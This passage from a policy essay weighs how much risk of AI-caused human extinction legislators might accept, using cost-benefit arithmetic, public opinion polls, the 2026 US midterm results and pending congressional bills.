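That is more than the United States' annual output per person, about $85,000. On Jones's main assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output a year for a decade to reduce the danger, even if it places no value on future generations. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of output to limit COVID-19, which carried about a 0.3% risk of death. The 15.8% depends on guesses about how well the spending would work, but Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. A legislator could vote for such spending as a way to save lives without saying how much risk should remain.

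### Is the tradeoff taboo or tragic?

If AI only made people richer, accepting a chance of extinction to get it would be a taboo tradeoff of lives against money. If it also cured diseases, banning it would lead to deaths too, and the choice would look more like a tragic tradeoff of lives against lives. Legislators might then gain some respect by debating it openly, as the manager in the hospital experiment did by deliberating for a long time.

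Whether the numbers support this description depends on the risk. About 62 million people die in the world each year. Suppose that AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, or 6.2 million a year. The yearly chance of extinction that would cause as many expected deaths is:

6,200,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1,300

Below that level, AI would save more lives than it was expected to take. At a 1% yearly risk, the expected toll of 82 million each year is greater than the number of people who now die from all causes, so even preventing every other death wouldn't make up for it. Jones's second model can justify much larger risks because society takes them only once and enjoys the longer lives permanently.

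Delay complicates the comparison. Robert, the hospital manager, had one liver and two dying boys, and waiting would have saved neither. Congress could slow the most dangerous models and still allow AI tools built for medicine, or it could wait until the risk was lower. If ten years' delay cost 62 million lives but reduced a one-time risk of extinction from 5% to 0.5%, it would prevent:

(5% − 0.5%) × 8,200,000,000 = 369 million expected deaths

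*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of 933 Australians supported a ten-year delay for this reduction in catastrophic risk, and most supported even a 50-year delay.

The same survey is the best available evidence on whether people see the tradeoff as taboo. Half of the participants would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Consider a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years. If he wanted only to live as long as possible on average, he would accept any risk of immediate death up to one in three, because:

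(1 − 1/3) × 60 years = 40 years

People who refuse a 1% risk must have other reasons. They may care about their children or the survival of humanity, or doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Some may simply believe that nobody should gamble with everyone's lives, and the promise of longer lives wouldn't persuade them. But half of the participants didn't refuse outright, so the taboo is far from universal.

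Opponents could also challenge the description of the choice as tragic. AI companies and their investors would profit from faster development whether or not it helped patients, and a member who spoke only about cures would seem to be hiding this. The description is most convincing when a specific medical benefit depends on a specific risk, which is rarely true of a general-purpose model.

### What voters say they would accept

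Noetel's survey also found that 94% of Australians want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where a passenger's risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Forecasters with good records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. That is far higher, although a risk per flight has no obvious equivalent for a model that millions of people use at once. Noetel favours stronger regulation, and people may demand airline-level safety from AI more readily in a survey than when it would delay something they want.

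American pollsters have asked about concern and policy more often than about what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

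The preference for slowing down implies that most Americans would tolerate some risk, but it doesn't indicate how much. This makes it easy for legislators to take a position, since they can promise "safety standards" and let each voter imagine a different standard. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. The institute campaigns for regulation, but the result is consistent with the other polls.

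Fear of extinction has had little effect on which issues voters consider important. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two main issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI highly as an issue. The pollster Lakshya Jain thought opinion could change quickly once people felt the effects, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If so, extinction would remain an abstract worry until it happened, but a disaster with survivors would be politically dangerous.

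*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction are a poor way to build a public movement for AI safety. If campaigners talk about more familiar harms instead, legislators will face even less pressure to say what chance of extinction they would tolerate.

Concern about AI causing human extinction is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The parties would find it harder to share blame for a risk limit if their voters disagreed about whether the danger was real.

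### The 2026 elections and Congress

The November 2026 elections were the first national test of AI as a campaign issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local contests. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly.

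This suggests that candidates can support AI rules without losing much support. It is only weak evidence that they could support a numeric risk tolerance, because a candidate can promise to protect children or jobs without saying that any number of deaths is acceptable. The Democrats' large victory also makes it hard to tell whether the safety groups helped their candidates or mostly backed people who would have won anyway.

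Some politicians now discuss extinction directly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced models, with penalties based on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. That month President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards he called such fears a hoax, according to SmarterArticles.

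Sanders and Casar would tolerate no risk from superintelligence, while Trump denies that the risk exists. Neither position requires a politician to defend a specific level of risk above zero. The sponsors of the other main bills accept both that advanced AI is dangerous and that companies should keep building it, so they can't as easily avoid the question of how much risk is acceptable. They have mostly proposed that a regulator or private verifier answer it for each model.
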